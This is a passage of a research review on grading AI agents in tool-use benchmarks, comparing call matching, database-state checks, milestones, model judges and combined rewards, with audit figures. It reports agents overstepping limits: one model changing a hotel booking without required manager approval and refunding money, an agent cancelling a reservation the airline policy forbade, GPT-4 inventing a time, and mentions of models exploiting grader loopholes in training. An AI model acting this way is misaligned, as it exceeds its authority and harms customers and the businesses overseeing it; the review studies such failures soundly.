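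When the conversation ends, the system extracts the changes e that the agent made. Li, Ko and colleagues define the verdict as

V = ∏ cᵢ(sₙ, e, ρ), for i = 1 to m,

where ρ is the trace, each cᵢ is 1 or 0, and m here is the number of checks. The formula allows any mixture of checks, but the main one in every task is a comparison of the final database with a single expected state. If they differ, the software lists the fields that don't match. Only 30 tasks add a check on the agent's final message, which a language model grades. In the other 477, an agent that does the right thing and describes it wrongly still passes.

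Li, Ko and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. Repetition matters because a small failure rate adds up. An agent that completes a task 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing it 20 times in a row (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
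| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have average scores too close to separate, but Opus passed every attempt on almost twice as many tasks. Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once but passed every attempt on only 68. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the five models, passing all 20 attempts on 231 tasks and failing all 20 on 147. It may be unable to do some of those 147 tasks, and on others it may have kept choosing a reasonable outcome that differs from the expected one. The counts can't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

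The counts are easier to interpret than the percentages Li, Ko and colleagues report for 20 successes in a row. They estimate these percentages by raising each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power, so a task passed in 19 of 20 runs still counts as 0.36 of a success. GPT-5.4 scores 30.6% by this method, though it passed only 25.2% of the tasks every time.

The researchers also asked how many failures a weaker grader would have missed. They applied three crude tests of completion, each stricter than the last, to 79,853 failed runs by 12 models.

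- In 84.9% of the failed runs, the agent ended the conversation properly, with a final message and no open question.
- In 80.9%, it had also made at least one call that changes data.
- In 67.2%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error.

So two-thirds of the failures looked finished on all three tests. In the database, 78% of the failed runs had a wrong value in some field, 43% had an extra change and 25% lacked a required change. These figures count every run that failed the state check as a failure, including any correct runs it failed by mistake. They are also of little use for choosing between state checks and exact match, because none of the three tests compared the agent's calls with a reference.

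A state check can sometimes enforce company policy. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who wants to swap a suite for a cheaper room on a $1,450 booking, which requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and marked the ticket as solved. A grader that read the conversation might well have passed these runs. The state check failed them because, without approval, the booking should have stayed as it was, so obeying the policy and breaking it led to different records. But in the shop example, the final state is the same whether or not the agent waits for the customer's agreement.

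The same verdict can also serve as a reward in training. Microsoft's researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. The practice tasks came from outside the benchmark, and a run earned a reward only if it passed all its checks. After 50 training steps, the model left the hotel booking alone in all 20 attempts. The number of tasks it passed on every attempt rose from 38 to 107, and its average pass rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's. The gain carried over to new tasks, but the researchers measured it with the same kind of check they had used in training.

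A grader used for training has to be harder to exploit than one used only for a leaderboard, because the model has thousands of chances to find a loophole. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes an adapter for ThinkingBox that hides the checks, the expected changes and the user's private details from the model. The adapter also reports infrastructure failures separately, so a crashed server doesn't count against the agent. Li, Ko and colleagues, however, counted infrastructure failures as failed runs in the benchmark results.

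## The case for combining checks of calls, state and quality

In the shop example, strict call matching fails an agent that looks up the two orders in a different sequence, and comparing final databases passes an agent that never waited for the customer to agree. Many researchers have concluded that neither method is enough alone, so they check some calls and some of the state. They often add a language model to judge what code can't easily test, such as whether a message was clear. Their designs differ in which calls they compare, how they treat free text, and how they combine the results into one score.

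### Milestones and minefields

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) grades a run by its key events. The benchmark, built at Apple, has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools for tasks like sending messages and setting reminders. Each scenario lists milestones, events that must happen, and may also list minefields, events that must not happen. Either can involve a tool call or the state.

In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

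1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent calls `search_contacts` with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the expected text, after milestone 3.

An agent that tries to send the message first, gets an error and then turns on the service can still earn full marks.

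The software saves a snapshot of the databases and calls at every turn. It compares each milestone with each snapshot and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1. The comparison is exact for the cellular setting, uses AST match for a call, and measures word overlap for the text of a message. A geometric mean combines these parts, so a wrong phone number can reduce a milestone's similarity to 0 even if the text is perfect. The software then assigns milestones to snapshots in the way that gives the highest average without breaking the required order. With M milestones v₁ to v_M, and zᵢ for the snapshot assigned to vᵢ, the score is

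score = N × max (1/M) Σ sim(vᵢ, zᵢ), for i = 1 to M,

where N is 0 if the run matches a minefield and 1 otherwise.

Minefields are mainly for tasks that an agent should recognise as impossible. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but isn't given the tool that supplies it. GPT-4 invented a time and passed it to `timestamp_diff`, a call the scenario's author had listed as a minefield, so the run scored 0. A state check would have missed this error because the tool only does a calculation. In the shop, an author could list cancelling any order except 18 as a minefield, which would catch the extra cancellation of order 17 that the in-order and subset modes let through. This still wouldn't check the rule about waiting for the customer, and Lu and colleagues list mandatory confirmation among the problems that ToolSandbox doesn't address.

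The average gives partial credit, which helps with diagnosis. In one run, GPT-4o reached the turn limit before finishing, but the milestones show that it had turned on the services it needed and requested its location. Converting partial credit into a pass or a fail is riskier. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a ToolSandbox scenario as a success if it scores above 0.55. Suppose the shop test had four milestones, one for each order lookup and one for each change. An agent that forgot to cancel order 18 would score 0.75 and pass.

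### Comparing only the calls that change something

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) also compares an agent's calls with a reference, but leaves out every call that only reads data. The benchmark, built at Meta, simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. The reference is the shortest set of state-changing calls that completes the task, together with a graph of which calls depend on which.

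1. It counts the agent's state-changing calls. The agent must have used the same tools as the reference, the same number of times.
2. It takes each reference call in turn and looks for an unmatched call by the agent to the same tool.
3. It compares the arguments. Identifiers, such as the number of the email to reply to, must match exactly. For free text, a language model gets the user's request and both versions, and decides whether they are equivalent.
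4. It checks that the agent had already made every call on which this one depends.
5. If the task specifies a time, it checks that the agent acted no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

The run passes if every reference call finds a match. In the shop, the order of the lookups no longer matters, "placed in error" would probably pass as a reason, and an extra cancellation fails at the first step. Gaia2 also treats a message to the user as a state-changing call, so an author could put a request for confirmation in the reference and make both changes depend on the customer's reply. An agent that made the changes before the reply would then fail.

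Froger and colleagues tested this grader on 450 runs that people had labelled, and compared it with a language model judging each whole run by itself. The combined grader matched the labels on 98% of runs, and 99% of the runs it passed were correct. The model alone matched the labels on 72%, and only 53% of the runs it passed were correct. Both graders used a language model, so the difference suggests that giving the model a narrow question about two pieces of text helps. But the researchers tested the grader only on their own environment, where the tools are already labelled as reading or writing.

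Counting calls also makes the grader stricter than a state check. If an agent entered "9 Elm Street", noticed the mistake and corrected it, the database would end up right, but the run would fail for having two address updates instead of one. That is harsh for an address but reasonable for an email, because the first version can't be recalled. A run would also fail if the agent used a different tool with the same effect. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) deals with this second problem by accepting any tool from a listed group of equivalents, and it also checks for required values and minefields. An optional language model can be used to recognise equivalents that the list misses, but the researchers switched it off for all their reported results.

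### A weighted sum for training

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, combine calls and state in a reward for reinforcement learning:

R = α·R_traj + (1 − α)·R_state − γ·P_length

R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match the reference, R_state measures whether the final databases are equivalent, and P_length penalizes unnecessarily long sequences of calls. The weights α and γ set the balance. Xu and colleagues combine these measures because a task often has several valid solutions, and neither a reference trace nor a final database is enough by itself to determine whether a run is one of them. For example, independent lookups can come in any order, and a parameter like `limit`, which caps the number of search results, can take many harmless values. The researchers also mark the arguments whose values don't affect correctness.

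They trained models with five values of α and tested them on BFCL. Using only state (α = 0) or only calls (α = 1) gave worse results than balancing the two, and the best score, 41.38%, came from α = 0.5. This is evidence that the mixture is a better training signal, but not that it gives more accurate verdicts, because the experiment never compared the reward with expert judgment.

A sum also behaves differently from the products used in most graders. Suppose that α is 0.5, R_traj is the share of reference calls the agent matched, and the length penalty is zero. In the shop, an agent that entered "9 Elm Street" would match four of the five calls and score 0.40. An agent that skipped `get_user` but made both changes correctly would score 0.90. These intermediate scores help in training because a model that rarely completes a whole task can still learn which attempts were better. However, an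 agent that made all five calls without waiting for the customer's agreement would score the full 1.00, because neither part of the reward tests for it.

### Language models as judges

A model judge can look for errors like that one. The judge is a language model prompted with the user's request, the trace or final answer, and usually a rubric (a list of criteria). It returns a verdict or a score. It needs no reference calls or database access, and it can accept a solution that nobody foresaw.

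Several papers from 2026 use judges for this flexibility. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents to choose tools over long tasks. They measure how closely an agent's choice of tools matches a reference path, but because several paths may solve the same task, they also have GPT-4o decide from the whole trace whether the agent succeeded. The two measures can rank methods differently. On one benchmark, ToolLLM matched the reference more closely than WebDreamer (50.1 to 48.0), but GPT-4o judged that WebDreamer completed more tasks (37.3% to 31.5%). The scores alone don't show whether the judge recognised good solutions missing from the reference or was too generous to WebDreamer.

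Rubrics differ in their criteria. The judge in *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) assesses whether the agent met the user's goals, whether the tools' outputs support its final statements, and whether it made redundant calls. The prompt ties scores to proportions, so a 9 or 10 for support means the outputs back 90% to 100% of the statements. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) has separate categories for tool choice and argument accuracy, which a call matcher would normally check. It also uses a smaller judge for rewards during training.

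*MCP-Atlas* (2026) gives a grader a narrower task. The test's author lists separately verifiable claims that a correct answer must contain, and the score depends on those claims. The reference calls serve only to diagnose failures. This method suits questions, where the agent only has to give an answer. It suits the shop less well, because the claims there might be that order 17 is going to 9 Elm Road and that order 18 is cancelled, and an agent could state both without having changed anything.

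### Tool-Veritas and the limited judge

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, guard against this by not letting the judge overturn a failed state condition. Their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, covers 16 areas, including file systems, banking and travel. As in AppWorld, code tests the state against a list of conditions, but it does so after every turn. The task fails if any condition fails, however good the agent's messages were. If all the conditions pass, a language model may assess what they can't express, such as whether the agent communicated well, followed policy and gave the user an adequate confirmation. The agent has a limited number of attempts to correct a failed call, and the benchmark records whether it succeeded at first or only after a repair.

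The researchers ran six models on 70 tasks each and compared Tool-Veritas's 420 verdicts with those of experts who had read the traces. The verdicts matched in 401 cases, or 95.5%. In the other 19, Tool-Veritas rejected a run that the experts considered correct.

| Model | Passed the state conditions | Passed Tool-Veritas | Passed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
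| GLM-5 | 63 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 37 | 41 |
| Total | 348 | 346 | 365 |

The judge hardly affected the outcome. It failed only two runs that had passed the state conditions, so at least 17 of the 19 errors came from the conditions. The experiment is therefore good evidence for carefully written state conditions, but little evidence of how well the judge works. Under the rule, a correct run that fails the state conditions also fails overall, even if the judge recognises that it is correct.

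The errors were also spread unevenly among the models, so a grader can agree with experts 95% of the time and still rank models differently. The experts passed the same number of runs for GPT-4o-mini, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.6, but the Tool-Veritas benchmark put GPT-4o-mini three or four runs behind the other two. The experts also passed equal numbers of runs for Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, which the benchmark scored four runs apart.

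The lack of false positives is encouraging, but the experts rejected only 55 runs, so there were few chances for one. Even if those runs were independent, a grader that wrongly passed 5% of incorrect runs would have about a 6% chance of passing none of them. Vaghasiya and colleagues also built Tool-Veritas themselves. Its agreement with experts is higher than that of four established benchmarks in their accompanying audit, but the tasks and some of the models were different. They present the result as support for the design, not as a controlled comparison between benchmarks.

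### Four graders on the same runs

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, avoided that problem by applying several graders to the same runs. Two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks from τ²-bench. Each agent did every task three times under each of four safety settings, for a total of 2,160 runs. Im compared four graders:

- Native scoring is the benchmark's own comparison with the reference state and any required calls.
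- The judge is GPT-4.1 mini, which gets the conversation and the tool calls but neither the reference nor the company's policy.
- The judge with policy is the same model with the policy document added to its prompt.
- The boundary check is a few lines of code that compare two facts: whether the reference contains any call that changes data, and whether the agent successfully made one.

The boundary check is deliberately crude. It fails an agent that changes data when it should have refused, or changes nothing when it should have acted. It doesn't test what the agent changed, so it would pass a shop agent that cancelled the wrong order.

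For comparison, Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the graders' verdicts or the reference. They judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.69 on the task and 0.48 on the decision to change data. On policy it was only 0.31, even after they had met to clarify the criteria and relabelled the runs. They disagreed on at least one label in 62 of the 120 runs and settled these cases in a meeting.

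Im applied the judge twice to every run, and it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of runs, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed. After Im weighted the human-labeled sample to represent all 2,160 runs, native scoring matched the human labels for task correctness 82% of the time, compared with 77% for the boundary check, 62% for the judge with policy and 58% for the judge without it.

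In one typical disagreement, a customer asked an airline to cancel a reservation, which the policy didn't allow. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. Native scoring failed the run and the judge passed it. The labelled sample contained 11 forbidden changes like this one. Im also tested stronger judges on the sample and gave them full transcripts, since the original judge had received shortened ones.

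| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |
| Boundary check | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy document made little difference to the two weaker models. It made GPT-5.6-Sol so strict that the model caught every forbidden change but also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct. A stronger model with more information was therefore not a better judge, at least with this prompt.

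The boundary check's perfect score on forbidden changes follows from how Im defined them. Im counted a change as forbidden if the annotators thought it wrong and the reference contained no change, and the boundary check fails every run of that kind. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The boundary check caught 24 of them and native scoring caught 40. In most of the runs that the boundary check missed, the agent was right to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. However, native scoring also failed more correct runs than the boundary check did.

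None of the four main graders was useful for judging compliance with policy. Calling every run compliant would have matched the labels 69% of the time, while the best grader matched them 67% of the time. The annotators' own disagreements may explain part of this, but the result still raises doubts about designs like Tool-Veritas, which leave policy to the judge. The study is limited because Im was one of the two annotators, all the judges came from OpenAI, and the sample included only 11 forbidden changes.

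### The cost of each added check

Combining checks has an obvious drawback. Every check can be wrong, and if a run must pass all of them, each one is another way to fail a correct run. If k checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct runs, and their errors are independent, the combination fails

1 − 0.95ᵏ

of correct runs. That is 14% with three checks and 23% with five.

Im's experiment shows how easily a new check can go wrong. Under three of the four safety settings, a language model reviewed each change that the agent proposed. To save space, the reviewer received only recent messages and the first 800 characters of each. In one shop run, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the reviewer couldn't confirm that the order was pending and rejected a legitimate change five times. The system then ended the run. Across the experiment, the reviews didn't significantly reduce forbidden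 changes. The reviewer was a safeguard, not a grader, but a grader given a shortened trace could fail in the same way.

Good checks also take a lot of work to write. For ToolSandbox, one expert wrote the scenarios while another played the agent to test them, and the team then ran at least four rounds of tests with models. Lu and colleagues say that writing milestones requires detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which makes the benchmark hard to expand.

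One reply is that the checks don't have to be multiplied into a single verdict. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose reporting three results for each run,

c = (C_tool, C_task, C_outcome),

for whether the agent called its tools correctly, whether it completed the task, and whether the outcome passed verification. In the shop, an agent that skipped `get_user` but made both changes might score (0, 1, 1). A product would turn this into a plain 0. With separate results, a shop that doesn't require the lookup can disregard the first number, and a faulty check spoils only its own column. Researchers can also validate each check against the question it is supposed to answer, as Im did by asking the annotators about the task, the policy and the data separately.

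Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, and a company has to either release its agent or hold it back. So even when each check is reported separately, someone must decide which failures outweigh everything else. For example, an unauthorised cancellation might be enough to block a release, while a clumsy message might not. Im recommends running the boundary check alongside a judge, but didn't test any rule for combining their results.

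## How much correct work each method rejects

A strict match accepts one sequence of calls and fails every other, including the correct ones. In the shop example, suppose the agent must call `get_user` first and must look up each order before changing it. Two chains of two calls remain: `get_order(17)` followed by `update_address`, and `get_order(18)` followed by `cancel_order`. The agent can finish one chain before starting the other, or switch between them. The number of ways to interleave the chains is

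4! / (2! × 2!) = 6.

The earlier count of 12 assumed instead that the agent did all three lookups, in any order, before either change. All six orders here are correct and leave the same final state, as long as the customer agrees before each change. The reference is only one of the six, so a flawless agent that chose among them at random would pass a strict match one time in six. The share of correct runs that the grader fails, f, would be 5/6 with a strict match and 0 with a state check.

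The number of correct sequences rises steeply with the size of the task. Three orders that each need a lookup and then a change can be handled in 6!/(2!)³ = 90 sequences, and four orders in 2,520.

The agent might also check the shop's delivery times, a read that changes nothing and could come at any of six points in the run. It might word the cancellation reason in, say, five acceptable ways, or write "9 Elm Rd" for "9 Elm Road". The table adds these variations one at a time and counts how many of the correct runs each grader passes. The counts apply when the reference lists one value per argument and the conditions are the three given earlier: order 17 is going to "9 Elm Road", order 18 is cancelled, and nothing unrelated has changed.

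| Variation allowed | Correct runs | Strict match | Any-order match | Whole-state check | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Up to one extra read | 42 | 1 | 6 | 42 | 42 |
| Five wordings of the reason | 210 | 1 | 6 | 42 | 210 |
| Two spellings of the address | 420 | 1 | 6 | 42 | 210 |

Extra reads cause only call matching to reject correct work. Different wordings cause the whole-state check to reject it too, and the second spelling of the address causes all three methods to reject it, including the check of conditions.

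In this table, the whole-state check never rejects more correct work than the strict match. This holds whenever both use the same reference, the simulator is deterministic and only the agent changes the state. Under those conditions, an agent that makes exactly the reference calls must end in the reference state, so every run that passes the strict match also passes the whole-state check. Evaluators still have to measure how much less correct work the state check rejects and how many more incorrect runs it accepts.

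Counting sequences doesn't measure the difference, because real agents don't choose among them at random. Besides lowering scores overall, strict matching can give equally good models very different scores. A model that always handles orders in the same sequence as the reference would lose nothing, while one that always uses the opposite sequence would fail every time.

### Measured gaps in call matching

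Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EO-Gym*, scored the same runs with several matching rules. Their benchmark gives agents 35 tools for analysing satellite images and asks 1,436 questions, such as how an area has changed between two dates. For GPT-4.1-mini, the exact sequence of tools matched the reference at a rate of 0.365. The rate was 0.686 when extra calls were allowed between the reference calls, and 0.697 when order didn't matter either. (They call this last rule "any-order", but it allows extra calls, so it corresponds to the subset mode described earlier.)

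The gap of 0.332 does not mean that exact matching rejects a third of correct runs. The comparison covers only tool names, so a run with the wrong arguments can match. The rates also include failed attempts, because each question's figure is an average over every attempt up to the first correct answer. Extra calls account for 0.321 of the gap and call order for 0.011. GPT-4.1-mini made more than three times as many calls as the reference, and some of the extra calls may have been real mistakes.

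GPT-5.1's rate was only 0.368 even under the loosest rule, about half of GPT-4.1-mini's, yet it answered almost as many questions correctly on the first attempt (53% against 56%). At most 37% of questions could have had a correct first attempt that used every reference tool, so GPT-5.1 answered at least 16% of the questions correctly without using them all. Ma and colleagues think that it often relied on what it already knew instead of examining the images. Whether those answers count as correct work depends on whether the user wanted them to be based on evidence.

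How often models recover from errors is a more direct measure of how much correct work strict matching rejects. When Agarwal and colleagues ran BFCL's longer conversations and graded them by state, between 12% and 45% of each model's correct turns contained at least one failed call. A strict match would almost certainly have failed all of these turns, since a reference normally contains only calls that work. Most of the figures are hard to interpret because the test software required a tool call in every reply, and seven of the eight models kept making calls until they reached the limit. The eighth, Kimi-K2.5, usually stopped by itself, and 17.5% of its correct turns included a failed call.

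Even for single calls, comparing arguments can reject good answers. Agarwal and colleagues collected GPT-5.3-chat's answers to 155,611 items from five datasets and graded them with both BFCL's AST checker and their own. BFCL's checker accepted 35% of the answers and theirs accepted 86%. Of all the answers, 79,446 passed only their checker and 470 passed only BFCL's. The researchers traced the differences to five main causes.

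| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Order within a list | The model searches for "haunted house" and "mystery"; the reference has the same keywords reversed | Ignore the order of items |
| Omitted default | The model leaves out `page=0`, which the tool's description gives as the default | Read the default from the description |
| Text format | The model writes "15 June" and the reference "15th June" | Standardise the text, then compare its meaning |
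| Nested data | The model's answer is identical to the reference, but the checker doesn't recognise the data type and stops with an error | Add the type and compare each part |
| List of lists | The model's table of numbers is identical to the reference, but the checker reads the rows as alternative answers | Use the tool's schema to interpret the list |

The last two causes are software faults, and they help explain why the total is so large. BFCL's checker worked well on BFCL's own single-turn items, the data it was built for, where it rejected only 67 (about 3%) of the answers that the more lenient checker accepted. On ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversations, it accepted nothing. The total therefore mostly measures what happens when researchers reuse a checker on data in a different format. It is also accurate only if the more lenient checker is right. Agarwal and colleagues tested theirs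 with unit tests, manual review of random items and a model judge, but they give no error rate against experts.

A better checker doesn't help when the reference is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 of ConFETTI's references, or 14%. They also had to change the user's request in 86 conversations, nearly always because the reference assumed a year the user never gave. For example, a customer might ask for a flight on "the 25th of December" when the reference required 25 December 2023. A person reviewed only the items that GPT-5 flagged as suspected errors, so there may be more errors among the rest.

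Researchers who build agents for graphical interfaces, where an action is a tap or a click, met the same problem earlier. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people often give higher scores than trace matching does. It attributes this to datasets that record only one path through each task, although an agent could reach the same screen in several ways.

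In *CoCo-Agent* (2024), 118 of 500 actions that a model predicted from recorded phone screens differed from the recorded action. A manual check found that only 54 of these clearly contradicted the task. The other 64 were consistent with the user's goal, and 25 of them would have led to a similar next screen. After typing a search, for example, a user can press enter, tap the magnifying glass or choose a suggestion.

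Even if a matcher wrongly rejects only a small share of steps, it can fail a large share of correct tasks, because each step is another chance for an error. If all 64 actions and the 382 that matched were correct, the matcher rejected 14% of correct steps. If its errors were independent, it would fail 54% of flawless five-step runs. If we count only the 25 actions that led to a similar screen as wrongly rejected, the rates fall to 6% of steps and 27% of runs.

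Such a score can still be useful for comparing models. *You Only Look at Screens* (2023) defends step-by-step matching by citing earlier research that found it correlates with people's estimates of task completion. Its matching is also fairly tolerant, since a click counts if it lands within 14% of the screen's size from the recorded click. A correlation supports using the score to rank agents that behave similarly, but it is weak evidence of what share of tasks an agent completes.

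### Correct work that state checks reject

State checks allow for different paths to the same outcome, but they still compare one version of the outcome with another. In an audit that Vaghasiya and colleagues published in July 2026, three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%).

| Benchmark | What the grader uses | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
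|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | AST match and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-bench | Database comparison and checks on messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model, judging claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model, judging the run | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Replacing code with a model judge evidently does not prevent wrong verdicts. LiveMCPBench, which uses a model judge, had the highest rate of them, and its score also moved by up to 18.9 points between repeated runs. The comparison between benchmarks is rough, however, because their tasks differ and the researchers ran only one agent on each, Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the rest.

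The percentages combine both kinds of error. Vaghasiya and colleagues separate them only for τ²-bench, where the grader failed eight correct runs and passed three incorrect ones. Eight of 112 runs is 7%, so f was at least 7%, and higher still if the agent got many runs wrong.

Vaghasiya and colleagues looked more closely at 50 longer BFCL conversations. The grader marked 25 as failures, 20 of them for a state mismatch. Some of those 20 were real failures, such as a missing action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in a detail unrelated to the request, or the checker compared a whole record when only a few fields mattered. The researchers don't say how many fall into each group, so the number of grader errors is unknown.

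One τ²-bench run failed even though the agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the expected state and answered the customer correctly. The customer asked to cancel two flight reservations and wanted to know the total cost of her other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent told her $708. The run failed because the grader searched the agent's final message for "1628", a total that included the flights she was cancelling. The audit labels this case as retail, although it concerns flights. Either the label is wrong or the retail sample contains tasks from another domain, so the 9.8% may not describe the retail tasks alone.

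An error in the opposite direction, where the grader passes a run that experts fail, is harder to judge. In one run, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without making the return. The grader passed the run because the reference also left the database unchanged, but the experts failed it. Vaghasiya and colleagues call this a reward for doing nothing. However, the task's author may have chosen that reference because they thought the agent should not make the return. The experts judged whether the agent had achieved the user's objective, and by that standard a justified refusal can look like a failure.

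### Failed runs that were correct

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed a sample of 150 public runs, from five benchmarks, that official graders had marked as failed. In each run, an agent operated a browser or desktop. They concluded that 122 were real failures, 16 were correct runs that the grader had rejected, and 7 came from broken tasks. The evidence for the other 5 was unclear.

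| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures reviewed | Correct runs | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | State of a desktop computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Fields in business records | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

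WorkArena's result suggests that a state check can be fair when the request determines which fields should change. But with no wrongful rejections in 24 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. In WebArena, one agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. One of OSWorld's broken tasks asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

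The labels behind these totals are uncertain because reviewers disagreed about which verdicts were wrong. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The labels also depended on whether the models saw screenshots. Without them, one model found 8 rejected correct runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

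An audit of failures also answers a different question from f. Let q be the share of failed runs that were really correct, and s the reported pass rate. If the grader passes no incorrect runs, then

f = q(1 − s) / (s + q(1 − s)).

If 10.7% of officially failed tasks were actually done correctly (Dong and colleagues' overall q), the share of correct work rejected, f, would be 30% for an agent that officially passes 20% of tasks, 10% for one that passes half, and 3% for one that passes 80%. The same q can therefore mean that a grader rejects a large share of correct work or very little, depending on the agent's pass rate.

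*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reviewed every run that the test scripts had passed in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the desktop benchmark. It found no false positives, but it did find correct runs among the failures. In one, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with a typed command instead of the menus, and the script failed it. A state-based grader can still depend on the agent's path if it looks for the result only where the usual path would leave it. The errors in Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, were also all cases of correct work being rejected.

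### A repaired benchmark

The clearest measurement of how much repairs can recover comes from data engineering. ELT-Bench asks an agent to extract data from several sources, load it into a warehouse and transform it into tables. The grader compares each column with a reference, and a table passes only if all its columns match. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) found that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 46 of the 203 tables, or 22.7%. They then examined all 660 mismatched columns from the 81 tasks in which the agent had produced tables but failed.

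The agent was at fault in 442 columns. In another 156, its output was correct but the grader rejected it. (Zanoli and colleagues call these "false positives", but here they count as false negatives.) Another 32 columns had ambiguous descriptions, and 30 had reference values that no reasonable reading of the task could produce.

A typical rejected column gave countries' growth rates. The agent's value for Aruba was 0.0441, while the reference value was 4.41, and all 178 values differed by a factor of 100. The description asked only for a "rate". One faulty reference column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but its values were consistent only with marking posts by users whose reputation score was exactly 995, which ranked 306th.

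Zanoli and colleagues rewrote the grader to accept equivalent formats and removed the 30 faulty columns. They kept the ambiguous descriptions because real requests are often ambiguous too. The same agent's score rose to 66 tables, or 32.5%. Changing only the grader gave a score of 61, and removing only the columns gave 50.

The old grader's strictness builds up across a table. It rejected 156 of the 1,728 columns that the new grader accepts (9%), and 15 of the 61 whole tables that pass with the new grader and the original columns (25%). Tables have about 12 columns on average, so the share of rejected tables would be higher if the errors were independent.

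Three engineers checked the new grader without knowing either grader's verdict. They agreed with it on all 20 sampled columns that it had newly accepted. They also judged 7 of 15 columns that both graders rejected to be equivalent to the reference, which suggests that the new grader is still too strict. However, Zanoli and colleagues describe those 15 inconsistently. They say that neither grader agreed with the engineers on any of them, but both should have agreed on the other eight, which the engineers did not consider equivalent either.

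### What repairs cost in false positives

Correcting a wrong reference or deleting an impossible task removes false negatives without making the grader more lenient. Most other repairs make the grader accept more runs, which may include some incorrect ones.

A list of accepted values is the most cautious fix. For the cancellation reason, the shop could list "ordered by mistake", "placed in error" and a few others. Little incorrect work would get through, because a person has approved each entry, but the next model may use a correct wording that nobody listed. *LiteGUI* (2026) does the same for clicks and typing, comparing an action with every accepted alternative and keeping the best score. Its partial credit makes the method less cautious, since a click just outside the right button still earns almost half the credit for position, even though it does nothing for the user. That partial credit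 may still help in training.

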